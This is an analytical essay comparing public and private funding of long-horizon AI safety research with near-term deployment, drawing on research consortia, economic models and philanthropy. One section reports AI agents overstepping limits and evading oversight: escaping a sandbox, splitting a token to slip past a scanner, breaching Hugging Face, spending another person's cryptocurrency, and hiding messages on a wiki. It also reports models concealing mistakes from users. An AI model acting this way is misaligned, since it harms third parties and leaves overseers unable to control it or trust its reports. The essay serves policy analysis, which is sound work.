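There is a good case that the change was a sensible correction. In a 1991 survey, executives from member companies listed better equipment among the most useful results of SEMATECH's work. Intel believed that better production had saved it $200 million to $300 million, in return for about $17 million a year. Flamm and Wang point out in *SEMATECH Revisited* that members kept SEMATECH going after the federal subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than they had before. This suggests that they found its research useful. Their satisfaction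 is weaker evidence about the value of long-horizon research, because SEMATECH had never done much of it. A 1992 plan prioritised bringing in new generations of technology more quickly.

Irwin and Klenow studied how SEMATECH affected its members' total research spending, including their contributions to the consortium. Spending should rise if the consortium committed companies to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, and fall if it let them share work that each would otherwise have done alone.

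The economists used financial data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 American companies whose main business was semiconductors, including only six of SEMATECH's 14 members. They compared members' and non-members' annual research spending as a share of sales, adjusting for each company's usual level of spending, its spending in the previous year, its age, and industry-wide changes.

Membership appeared to lower research spending by about 1.4% of sales. In 1991, that came to roughly $300 million, or 9% of what the whole sample would otherwise have spent. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 current and former members. Of the five that replied, three reported no effect on their total spending and two reported a reduction.

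This may have been a good thing, even though it looks like crowding out. If 14 companies each planned to test the same machine, they could test it once together, learn just as much and save most of the money. Irwin and Klenow favoured this explanation, and argued that it gave the government no reason to pay, since companies already gain by sharing costs.

Flamm and Wang later found serious errors in the study. The published article had swapped two sets of results and reported one estimate as a fall of 1.04 percentage points instead of 0.01. Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998. Their results still suggested that SEMATECH had reduced its members' spending somewhat, but the estimates were very imprecise and changed with the choice of companies and years.

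They also rejected the argument about subsidies. Sharing the early stages of research can make a company's own follow-up projects cheap enough to be worth doing, so a consortium might lead to research that nobody would otherwise have done. The $300 million figure is best treated as a rough guess. Neither study measured how long companies were willing to wait for results, so the dispute doesn't settle whether SEMATECH made its members more short-sighted.

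### EPRI after utilities began to compete

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is a cleaner test because its members' incentives changed while the organisation survived. American utilities created it in 1972 as an alternative to a federal agency that Congress had proposed, according to the EPRI Journal (2022). EPRI's *Research Highlights by the Decade* records that its founder, Chauncey Starr, believed society's only justification for supporting research was to make the world better for the future.

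According to Issues in Science and Technology, EPRI had always favoured applied research, partly because practical engineers dominated it. It could still plan some years ahead. Ric Rudman, its chief operating officer, told the EPRI Journal (1997) that most research consortia had once worked on projects with horizons of five to ten years.

Each utility originally paid dues set by a fixed formula based on its revenues, its number of customers and how much power it generated. According to the National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development*, each utility received all of EPRI's results in return, and the board and a committee of technical experts from the utilities decided how to divide the money. This suited the utilities because they were local monopolies, so sharing research did them no harm, and regulators let them recover the cost from their customers.

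In the 1990s, the United States began to open the electricity market to competition, so a utility that paid for shared research might be helping a rival. Members' contributions to EPRI fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996, according to GAO. Of the 80 companies GAO contacted, 12 had left EPRI, and most of the others had stayed but reduced their payments. Research managers said they now judged projects by whether the work would soon help lower electricity prices. Many companies moved money from shared, longer-term work to private projects with a quick payback.

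A smaller utility research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a similar experience. It had attracted more than two dozen members from several countries, but their participation and support shifted significantly once American states began to propose deregulation, according to MIT (1998).

EPRI responded by letting its members choose from a list of projects. Each project went ahead only if enough companies bought a share, and a company that didn't pay for a project couldn't see the results. By 1997, only about 10% of companies supported most or all of the programme. EPRI also promised results at a fixed price and on a fixed schedule, which gave its managers a strong incentive to watch milestones closely.

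The menu had advantages. In the 1980s, people worried that only about 10% of the results in some areas came into wide use within three to five years. According to the National Academies, that worry largely disappeared once users had to commit money in advance. But EPRI's managers acknowledged that members would not choose certain long-term or risky projects.

To make up for this, EPRI's board reserved about 12% of the budget for "strategic research". Half of this money went to the ordinary business units and half to a separate unit for long-term or speculative work. About a quarter of the programmes lasted several years. The National Academies judged that the arrangement was working reasonably well, although their account relied on interviews with EPRI's own managers.

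EPRI's history fits the critics' argument closely. When members began to compete, they paid less and demanded quicker results, and EPRI changed its rules to keep its members. The utilities' research managers gave competition as the main reason, though it was probably not the only one, since utilities were cutting costs of every kind.

Rudman argued that competitors can collaborate, citing Kodak, Fuji, Nikon, Canon and Minolta, which had developed a new photographic system together and then competed to sell it. This example shows that rivals can cooperate on something they expect to sell soon, which few critics would deny. Rudman also thought that consortia would have to fill the gap as companies and the government cut their own long-term research, but he said that members "want to know how we can help them compete right now".

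EPRI has since made some early-stage research a shared obligation again. It says all members now fund its Technology Innovation programme as part of their membership. EPRI's price list for one member, East Kentucky Power Cooperative, shows a three-year commitment for 2023 to 2025, a minimum payment of $250,000 and a menu of individual programmes. The pressure towards quick results seems to change with the funding rules.

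### A consortium that pays for university research

The Semiconductor Research Corporation is the best counterexample to the idea that companies will not jointly fund slow research. Chip companies founded it in 1982, about the same time as MCC, and their fees have funded university research ever since. Several of its members, including Intel and IBM, also belonged to SEMATECH.

It probably survives partly because university research trains students, whom the member companies can hire. A member gets something useful within a few years even if the research takes much longer. In the earlier example, Project B was worth £0.6 million less than Project A to the member choosing between them. If B also trained graduates worth £0.7 million to that member, the member would choose B without becoming any more patient or generous.

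This remedy could work for AI safety, since AI companies also need people who know how to test and control their systems. It would work less well if the companies hired the graduates to build products instead. The Semiconductor Research Corporation also had an easier task, because its members expected to need better chips and didn't have to believe in a danger that might never arrive.

Critics should also be careful about generalising from MCC, SEMATECH and EPRI. More than 200 American consortia followed MCC, according to the IC² Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial*. The three are well known partly because they publicly ran into trouble or changed direction, and a consortium that kept to its original plan would have attracted less attention.

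### How far chips and electricity resemble AI safety

AI companies compete much more fiercely than electric utilities did in 1972, so an AI consortium, or a pooled fund with company donors, would start with members that compete with one another, as EPRI's did in the late 1990s. It would also find it harder to persuade them to fund its research. Research on better chips and cheaper electricity eventually makes money for the companies that paid for it, while much of the benefit of long-horizon safety research would go to people outside the industry.

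In one respect, AI companies may have a stronger common interest than SEMATECH's members did. A serious accident at one company could lead to strict rules for all of them and frighten away their customers, as nuclear utilities learned after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A company that takes this risk seriously has a selfish reason to help its rivals avoid disaster.

The evidence from the three consortia applies less to governments. A research council has no members who can stop paying at renewal or pick their favourite projects from a menu, the pressures that best explain what happened at MCC and EPRI. For research councils, critics have to rely more on the evidence about reviewers and politicians, which is thinner. The experiment on novelty took place at a single medical school, and DARPA's support for computer science shows that a government can choose to be patient.

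Timing is the largest difference. A better chip is still useful if it arrives three years late, but a method for controlling a dangerous AI system may be useless if it arrives after the system does. If events have more than about a 5% chance each year of making Project B's results worthless, and Project A is unaffected, A becomes the better choice for society as well. People who expect very powerful AI soon might therefore reject a fifteen-year safety project for the same reason an impatient company would, and prefer research that could produce a usable method within three years.

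## The case for funding near-term deployment first

People who would fund deployment first give several reasons. AI companies argue that systems become safer as people use them. Some computer scientists argue that society gains from AI only as fast as it learns to use it, and that preparing for accidents and attacks protects people better than restricting AI does. Campaigners want help for people whom AI harms now. Governments worry that a country without its own AI industry will have no say over safety. Some of these are better arguments for near-term safety work than for deployment. Doubts about a fifteen-year project may also lead a funder to prefer quicker safety research, but they are not a reason to fund deployment such as hospital software.

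### Learning from use

OpenAI releases gradually more capable systems and learns from how people use each one, an approach it calls *iterative deployment*. *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) says the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap. A developer who expects a leap can only practise for it, by treating current systems as more dangerous than they look, as OpenAI did when it at first declined to release GPT-2, an early language model. The company now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that in that case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

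Users try things that no tester thought of, and the developer can turn the resulting failures into new tests and safeguards. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, argues that some failures inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's statement inclined it to release a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI does allow for exceptions. For example, it might offer a risky system only to trusted users, or release the system's outputs but not the system itself.

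Even if OpenAI is right, its argument supports releasing AI more than subsidising it. Companies already release their products at their own expense, so a public grant adds little to what they learn about ordinary chatbots. It could add more in places they find hard to reach, such as hospitals.

The lessons also tend to stay inside the company. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) describe evidence from deployment as private and look for ways outsiders could study the same problems. A government that funds a hospital trial partly for safety reasons should require the hospital to record failures and publish them.

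### Slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. Their guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they published in 2025, describes a long series of steps between a new AI ability and its effects on society. Developers have to build the ability into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws may have to change.

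Each step takes time. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old by the standards of AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if the technology improves quickly.

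*AI as Normal Technology* concludes that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". A funder who agrees will want to spend money where people use AI. Narayanan's slides on the paper advise policymakers to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". Diffusion is the spread of a technology through society, and public money can speed it up by paying for training or new equipment in public services.

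*Resilience* is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare it with restricting access to dangerous AI. They argue that rivals can match the best models within months, so restrictions give defenders little extra time. When the internet brought new kinds of attack, defenders responded with better software, automated testing and rewards for people who reported weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to extend this kind of protection to schools, hospitals and power grids, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology. Such measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

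Much of this is near-term safety work. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) reports that the original essay also recommends research on risks that arise as AI reaches users. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it needs many agencies to work together, while a restriction may need only a presidential order. Their advice therefore does not support a budget that pays for computing capacity and start-ups but leaves hospitals open to attack.

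They also argue more directly against long-horizon safety research. They think people can keep AI under control without solving alignment, and that doing so doesn't seem to be particularly hard or to require any scientific breakthrough. If they are right, much of the research that critics want to fund is unnecessary.

### People harmed today

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied in 2023 to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that talk of hypothetical future risks distracts from the harm AI companies already do, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and flooding the world with synthetic media. The moral claim is that we know these people are suffering, we can often identify them, and some of them pay the taxes that fund the research.

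The UK's AI Security Institute has funded some work of this kind. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, chosen from more than 300 applications. One project studies how AI changes the skills workers need, and another tries to stop AI from working out where somebody took a photograph. The claim that AI already causes harm is also compatible with seeing it as a normal technology. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not rule out laws against misinformation, deepfakes and other present harms.

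However, helping people whom AI has harmed is different from paying for more AI. Somebody who lost a job because of a biased hiring program gains nothing from a subsidy for start-ups, and careless deployment could harm more people in the same way. Present suffering is a reason to fund deployment only where people suffer because a useful system has not reached them yet, as when a patient waits too long for a scan. A funder also has to weigh a certain but limited harm against a small chance of an enormous one, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about how to do so.

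### A say for countries without leading AI companies

If a country buys all its AI from abroad, foreign companies or their governments could cut it off, and it has little to bargain with when it asks for safer systems. At the G7 summit in 2026, leaders reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to guarantee their access to advanced models, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* Supporters of national AI industries conclude that a country must fund its own computing capacity and companies to have any influence over safety.

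Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* argues that countries that spread a new technology effectively have often grown faster than those that invented it. That growth is a good reason for a government to promote adoption, but it doesn't show that widespread use of AI gives a country more influence over how companies build it.

The British institute is a partial counterexample. It tests the most advanced models, although American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. Its influence comes from its skilled staff and from the companies' cooperation, which they could withdraw. This supports spending on testers and the computers they need more than general help for AI companies. Such spending could also feed a race, since every government can use the same argument to justify spending more on its own AI.

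### How governments took up these arguments

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to concentrate on security risks, such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and not to focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre would be industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing and would concentrate on demonstrable risks, including cyber attacks and biological weapons.

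Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names, but the British one kept its alignment team. Research on bias was the clearest loser in Britain, so the changes did not help people who put present harms first. Both governments shifted their attention towards dangers they could test for in existing systems and explain to voters as national security issues.

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 had three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It urged government and industry to adopt AI faster. It also recommended that DARPA lead research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems, so it did not treat deployment as a reason to ignore such work. The plan only makes recommendations, and Congress decides how much money each part receives.

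In February 2026, British ministers presented alignment research itself as a way to increase AI adoption. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced new money for alignment grants. In it, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said alignment research "tackles this head-on". The announcement also warned that without such research, powerful models could become difficult to control. On the same day, the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* presented UKRI's much larger AI strategy as a plan to put AI to work for the country's innovators.

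Presenting alignment research as a way to build public trust may have helped it win funding. But research on systems that don't exist yet will do little to make people trust a hospital chatbot. A minister who mainly wants trust could get it sooner by paying for product testing or an advertising campaign. If the public came to trust AI anyway, this reason for funding alignment would disappear, even if the alignment problem remained unsolved.

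### What economic models say about learning by adopting

Economists have studied whether society should adopt a risky technology quickly to learn about it. The answer depends mostly on whether people can stop using it if it turns out badly, and whether they have to use it to learn about the danger.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people can learn whether AI is harmful only by using it. In each of two periods, full adoption brings a benefit b. If AI is harmful, full adoption also does damage d, which is larger than b. A planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ and chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out after the first period with probability x. Benefits in the second period count for δ times as much as benefits in the first.

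Suppose the planner can abandon AI after bad news. Full adoption is worth b − μd in the first period. In the second, it is worth b if no harm has appeared, and nothing otherwise, because the planner stops. Full adoption is therefore worthwhile if

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0, so μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

The minus sign in the last bracket of Gans's draft appears to be a slip. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the planner should adopt AI if the chance of harm is below about 39%. Without the opportunity to learn, the limit would be 25%. Accepting an expected loss at first can therefore be sensible, because the planner may discover that AI is safe and benefit from it later.

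Now suppose that adoption is permanent. The value of learning is then proportional to x(1 − x). If nobody adopts AI, nobody learns anything, and if everybody adopts it, the knowledge comes too late to use. With the same numbers, the best levels of adoption in the first period are:

| Chance that AI is harmful | If people can stop using it | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
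| 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |

At a 30% chance of harm, everything depends on whether society can change its mind.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn simply by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at an average rate λ, however widely people use the technology, and each year without one is good news. If the initial chance of disaster is 30% and λ is 0.1 a year, that chance falls to about 14% after ten quiet years and 5% after twenty. An industry should adopt the technology when

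gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × long-run loss

where μ is the current chance that a disaster will ever come and η is the chance that the industry could not switch back afterwards. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up as μ falls. If the possible damage is large, a faster-improving technology calls for slower adoption, because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities.

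Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too quickly if they don't pay for all the damage they might cause. This is a problem for deployment funders, because their subsidies would make companies adopt even faster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it is better to keep the technology out of the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen.

A regulator may not know which kind of learning to expect. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, looked for rules with the best guaranteed result under any kind of learning. They recommend a fixed tax on risky research and a strict limit on experimentation, much like a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test a product on a small scale under supervision.

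The case for small trials is even stronger if limited use reveals a lot about harms. In Gans's model, 1% adoption has only a 1% chance of revealing a harm. A few hundred carefully monitored users might have a much better chance, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests.

### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

An AI *agent* is a system that carries out a task with little supervision, sometimes over days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company let some staff use a new agent. They told it to post the results of an experiment only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The agent spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and posted the results on a public website, as the benchmark's instructions specified. In another case, it split a security token into two pieces to get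 past a scanner that would have blocked it.

OpenAI's tests had missed this behaviour, partly because earlier models stopped when they met such obstacles. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the agent's misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is good evidence for iterative deployment, but it came from limited use inside one company, without a public release.

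Even this success had an effect that OpenAI couldn't reverse. OpenAI quickly took down the agent's post, but other people had already used the idea, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Nobody was hurt, but people could also use stolen data before it was taken down.

The next day, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack itself and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models had escaped during internal security tests run with reduced safeguards.

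A supporter of deployment can fairly reply that a dangerous test is no reason to stop a hospital from using a finished product. But the test does count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control is not particularly hard, because OpenAI had tried to isolate its models and failed. They could answer that better engineering would have kept the models isolated, and OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes.

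Other faults took longer to become public. OpenAI's agents used a neglected German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months, according to Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts there. OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks and told Engadget that it had kept quiet because it resembled others the company had already disclosed.

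*OpenAI discloses four more rogue incidents involving financial, medical, and government data* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one case, on 26 June, a model spent cryptocurrency from somebody else's wallet without permission, and OpenAI didn't discover this until September. OpenAI pointed out that these cases can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, but they do show that the company sometimes took months to notice.

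One case suggests that practice can also make a model worse. An agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, and an automated grader then marked some of the resulting answers correct. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has argued that a model becomes more likely to cheat again when a grader misses its cheating and rewards it. OpenAI says it has improved its grading and now monitors all such training.

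Real use reveals faults. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, includes 24 cases from public documents in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and attributes most of them to real use. But all 24 came from material the developers had published, often with few details. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) had already warned that public reports usually leave out an agent's reasoning and browsing history, which investigators need to work out what went wrong.

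The argument from use is therefore strongest for tools such as software that reads X-rays under a radiologist's supervision, because the radiologist can spot a mistake and the hospital can switch the software off. It is much weaker for an agent with internet access, which may cause damage in another organisation's systems before anyone notices.

### What would change a supporter's mind

People who favor learning from use should worry if models hide their faults. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found notes in which many copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, told themselves during training to conceal mistakes from the user, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). If investigators repeatedly found serious deception that had gone unnoticed through months of ordinary use, more use would no longer be a reliable way to find faults.

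Developers could also check whether lessons from one model help with the next. After each release, they could count how many serious failures were of a kind their existing tests covered. If a growing share were of new kinds, the fixes would be falling behind, and research on more general methods would look like a better investment.

OpenAI has changed its position somewhat. It said in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter that the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems. But monitoring today's agents is near-term safety work. To justify moving public money to long-horizon research, a supporter would want evidence that monitoring and isolation will fail against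 future systems, for example because each new model gets around them faster than engineers can improve them.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems start designing better versions of themselves, known as *recursive self-improvement*. They don't expect even this to produce superintelligence, because obstacles outside the technology would still slow it down. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. If agents gained those abilities and large effects followed within months, there would be much less time to build resilience and a stronger case for preparing control methods in advance.

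Supporters of a national AI industry might reconsider funding deployment first if companies abroad adopted safety methods funded by a country without leading AI companies. Forecasts of distant catastrophe are less likely to persuade people who prioritize present harms, because their argument is about whom society should help first. They would have more reason to fund long-horizon research if it also protected people today, for example by producing a method that stops AI agents from concealing mistakes.

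## The case that companies and philanthropists already fill the gap

Some people accept that governments spend little on long-horizon safety research but think companies and philanthropists have made up the difference. AI companies have to make their products controllable before customers will trust them, and wealthy donors now pay for research that companies neglect. On this view, the field needs able researchers more than money, and a government can't produce them by creating another fund.

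### Why companies pay for safety research

Companies have selfish reasons to do some safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts these reasons into reputation, regulation and usefulness. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users. European privacy law lets people demand that companies erase their data, so a company that can remove information from a trained model may avoid retraining it. If a model handles unusual inputs well, its developer can sell it for driverless cars or surgical robots.

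Safety also helps with recruitment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and that those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice afterward. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name such a practice whether or not it mattered to them.

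In late 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability research to teams for compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Few public programmes could find that many skilled people so quickly. But monitoring and safeguards are near-term safety work, so the move is weak evidence that companies will pay for research on systems they haven't built yet.

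### Giving in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker funded mostly by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Part of the growth came from donors it had begun to advise. They gave more than $100 million in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

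Much of this money has nothing to do with AI. The largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving has gone to global health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. In 2026, Coefficient Giving raised the amount it set aside for charities recommended by GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell looks for cost-effective ways to help poor people. Treating the rising total as safety spending would badly overestimate the growth in safety funding.

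One grant is plainly for long-horizon safety research. Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution, an alignment research organisation founded by the former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Of this, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. For comparison, the AI Security Institute has £66 million of public money a year for all its work, though Resolution may well spread its grant over several years.

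Berger expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, in what UA.News calls the largest IPO in history.

Berger's $40 billion is a projection for all causes, and AI donors divide their money between safety research and deployment much as governments do. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, fund research on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund AI-powered research on disease. Donors also fund deployment. The Gates Foundation and Anthropic have committed $200 million to programmes that use Anthropic's model Claude to screen vaccine candidates and help health workers and farmers, according to Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing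 for Its Consequences* (2026).

The new money also depends on the success of the companies that safety researchers are supposed to check. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how investors value those companies. In early 2025, Tuna and Moskovitz moved their stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated $500 million, to a non-profit vehicle, partly to dispel any impression of a conflict of interest. Their philanthropy can still profit from the stake, though they no longer can personally.

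*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. Another suggested that money for safety might matter less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. A crash would also cut tax revenue, but a government can borrow to keep a laboratory open.

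### Whether researchers are scarcer than money

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much of the new wealth might reach AI safety and how much the field could use well. In the main scenario, the money available each year rises from $0.22 billion in 2025 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the field can use only $0.92 billion. The field's capacity doesn't catch up until 2033. Chuzeville presents this as a scenario, not a forecast, and it rests on guesses about just two sources of money, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders.

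Funders do behave as if people were scarce. Resolution gets its full grant only if it manages to hire. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* appeals for founders to start new safety organisations and refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Good judges of proposals are also hard to find. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors coordinate grants, pays its evaluators 2% of the money that passes through them, according to Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026).

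If the number of researchers were fixed, more money would only raise their pay. If instead a 1% rise in pay attracts 1% more researchers, a 20% rise in spending would raise both pay and the number of researchers by about 10%, since total spending is one multiplied by the other. Half of the extra money would then buy more research, and the other half would raise existing researchers' pay. Nobody has measured how strongly researchers in this field respond to pay, but Resolution is counting on some response, since it pays well above the norm for universities and non-profits.

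Some of the people Resolution hires will come from other safety teams, which gain nothing from the move. A collective funder can avoid this by paying to train new researchers, as the Semiconductor Research Corporation did for chip companies. A shortage of researchers is therefore a reason to spend public money on doctoral places and fellowships.

There is also evidence that some good projects lack only money. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a pooled fund created by the AI Security Institute. The institute had already reviewed many proposals, and according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the gift would pay for more of those that had passed. Existing teams had written proposals that experts liked, but the fund could not afford them all.

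### When public money displaces private money

If donors already support safety research, public money might crowd theirs out. In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed that when a government taxes people who already give to a public good and spends the money on the same good, those people may, under certain conditions, cut their gifts by exactly the amount of the tax. This is called the *neutrality result* because total funding for the good does not change.

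Suppose two donors each have £90 million. Each cares about two things, the amount x it spends on other causes and the total G that everyone spends on safety research, and tries to make x × G as large as possible. If the other donor gives g, the best total from the first donor's point of view is half of its own money plus g:

G = (90 + g)/2

The donors are alike, so each gives g and the total is G = 2g. Then 2g = (90 + g)/2, so g = 30 and G = 60.

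Now the government taxes each donor £10 million and spends the £20 million on safety research. Each donor has £80 million left, and the equation becomes

2g + 20 = (80 + g + 20)/2, so g = 20 and G = 60

Each donor gives £10 million less because it sees the tax as a gift already made on its behalf, so safety research gets the same £60 million as before.

The result fails if the tax falls on people who weren't giving, because the donors are then no poorer and will put part of what they save back into safety. It also fails if the government taxes donors more than they were giving, because they cannot cut their gifts below zero. The table shows both cases, in millions of pounds.

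| Who pays the tax | Public spending on safety | Gift from each donor | Total for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| The two donors, 10 each | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| People who give nothing | 20 | 23.3 | 66.7 |
| The two donors, 40 each | 80 | 0 | 80 |

AI safety is closest to the case where the tax falls on people who give nothing. Most British taxpayers have never given money to alignment research, and Tuna and Moskovitz pay little British tax. Public money should therefore increase total funding, but perhaps by much less than the government spends. In the example, £20 million of public money adds only £6.7 million to the total.

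Donors might cut back less than this in practice. The example assumes that they care only about the total, whereas many people also want to give something themselves. It also treats all safety research as interchangeable, but a donor who supports theoretical work has little reason to stop because a government has begun testing chatbots.

A public programme can even attract private money, as CSIS argued about AI research in general. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, worth about £5.6 million, went through a selection process that the British government had already built, and the company would have needed time to copy it. The UK AI Security Institute also lists Microsoft, Anthropic and several foundations among the fund's backers. We don't know whether these backers would otherwise have spent the money on other safety research, and the long dispute over SEMATECH's effect on its members'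 research suggests that it will be hard to find out.

### What companies had published by 2024

Even if total funding is generous, some kinds of research could lack a funder. Delaney and colleagues looked for such gaps in papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server, kept the 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each to the category that fit it best. They then considered what a company would gain or lose from each kind of research, since companies don't publish everything they do.

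| Kind of research | Papers | What a company stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Training models on human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Impresses technical recruits and may lead to better models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Opens up high-stakes markets |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators |
| Reducing models' tendency to seek power | 3 | Could make AI agents less useful |
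| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more reliable, but some methods are still very theoretical |
| Safety by design | 2 | Unlikely to improve current products |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 | Also helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms | 1 | Could alarm the public or create legal liability |
| Safety among several interacting AI systems | 0 | Hard to say whose system is to blame for a failure |
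| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Suggests the company doesn't trust its own models |

The four largest categories account for 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues expected three neglected areas to stay neglected unless someone outside the companies funded them. The first was safety when several AI systems interact. The second was *model organisms*, simple AI systems that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous to study them. The third was *safety by design*, the search for kinds of AI that are safer from the start, for example because mathematicians can prove limits on what they will do.

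Even the largest category contained little of the slower research. Companies could use human feedback to improve a chatbot straight away. Other methods, such as *debate*, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge, were meant for a time when people can no longer judge a model's work unaided. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods that were ready to use, because these would bring benefits sooner.

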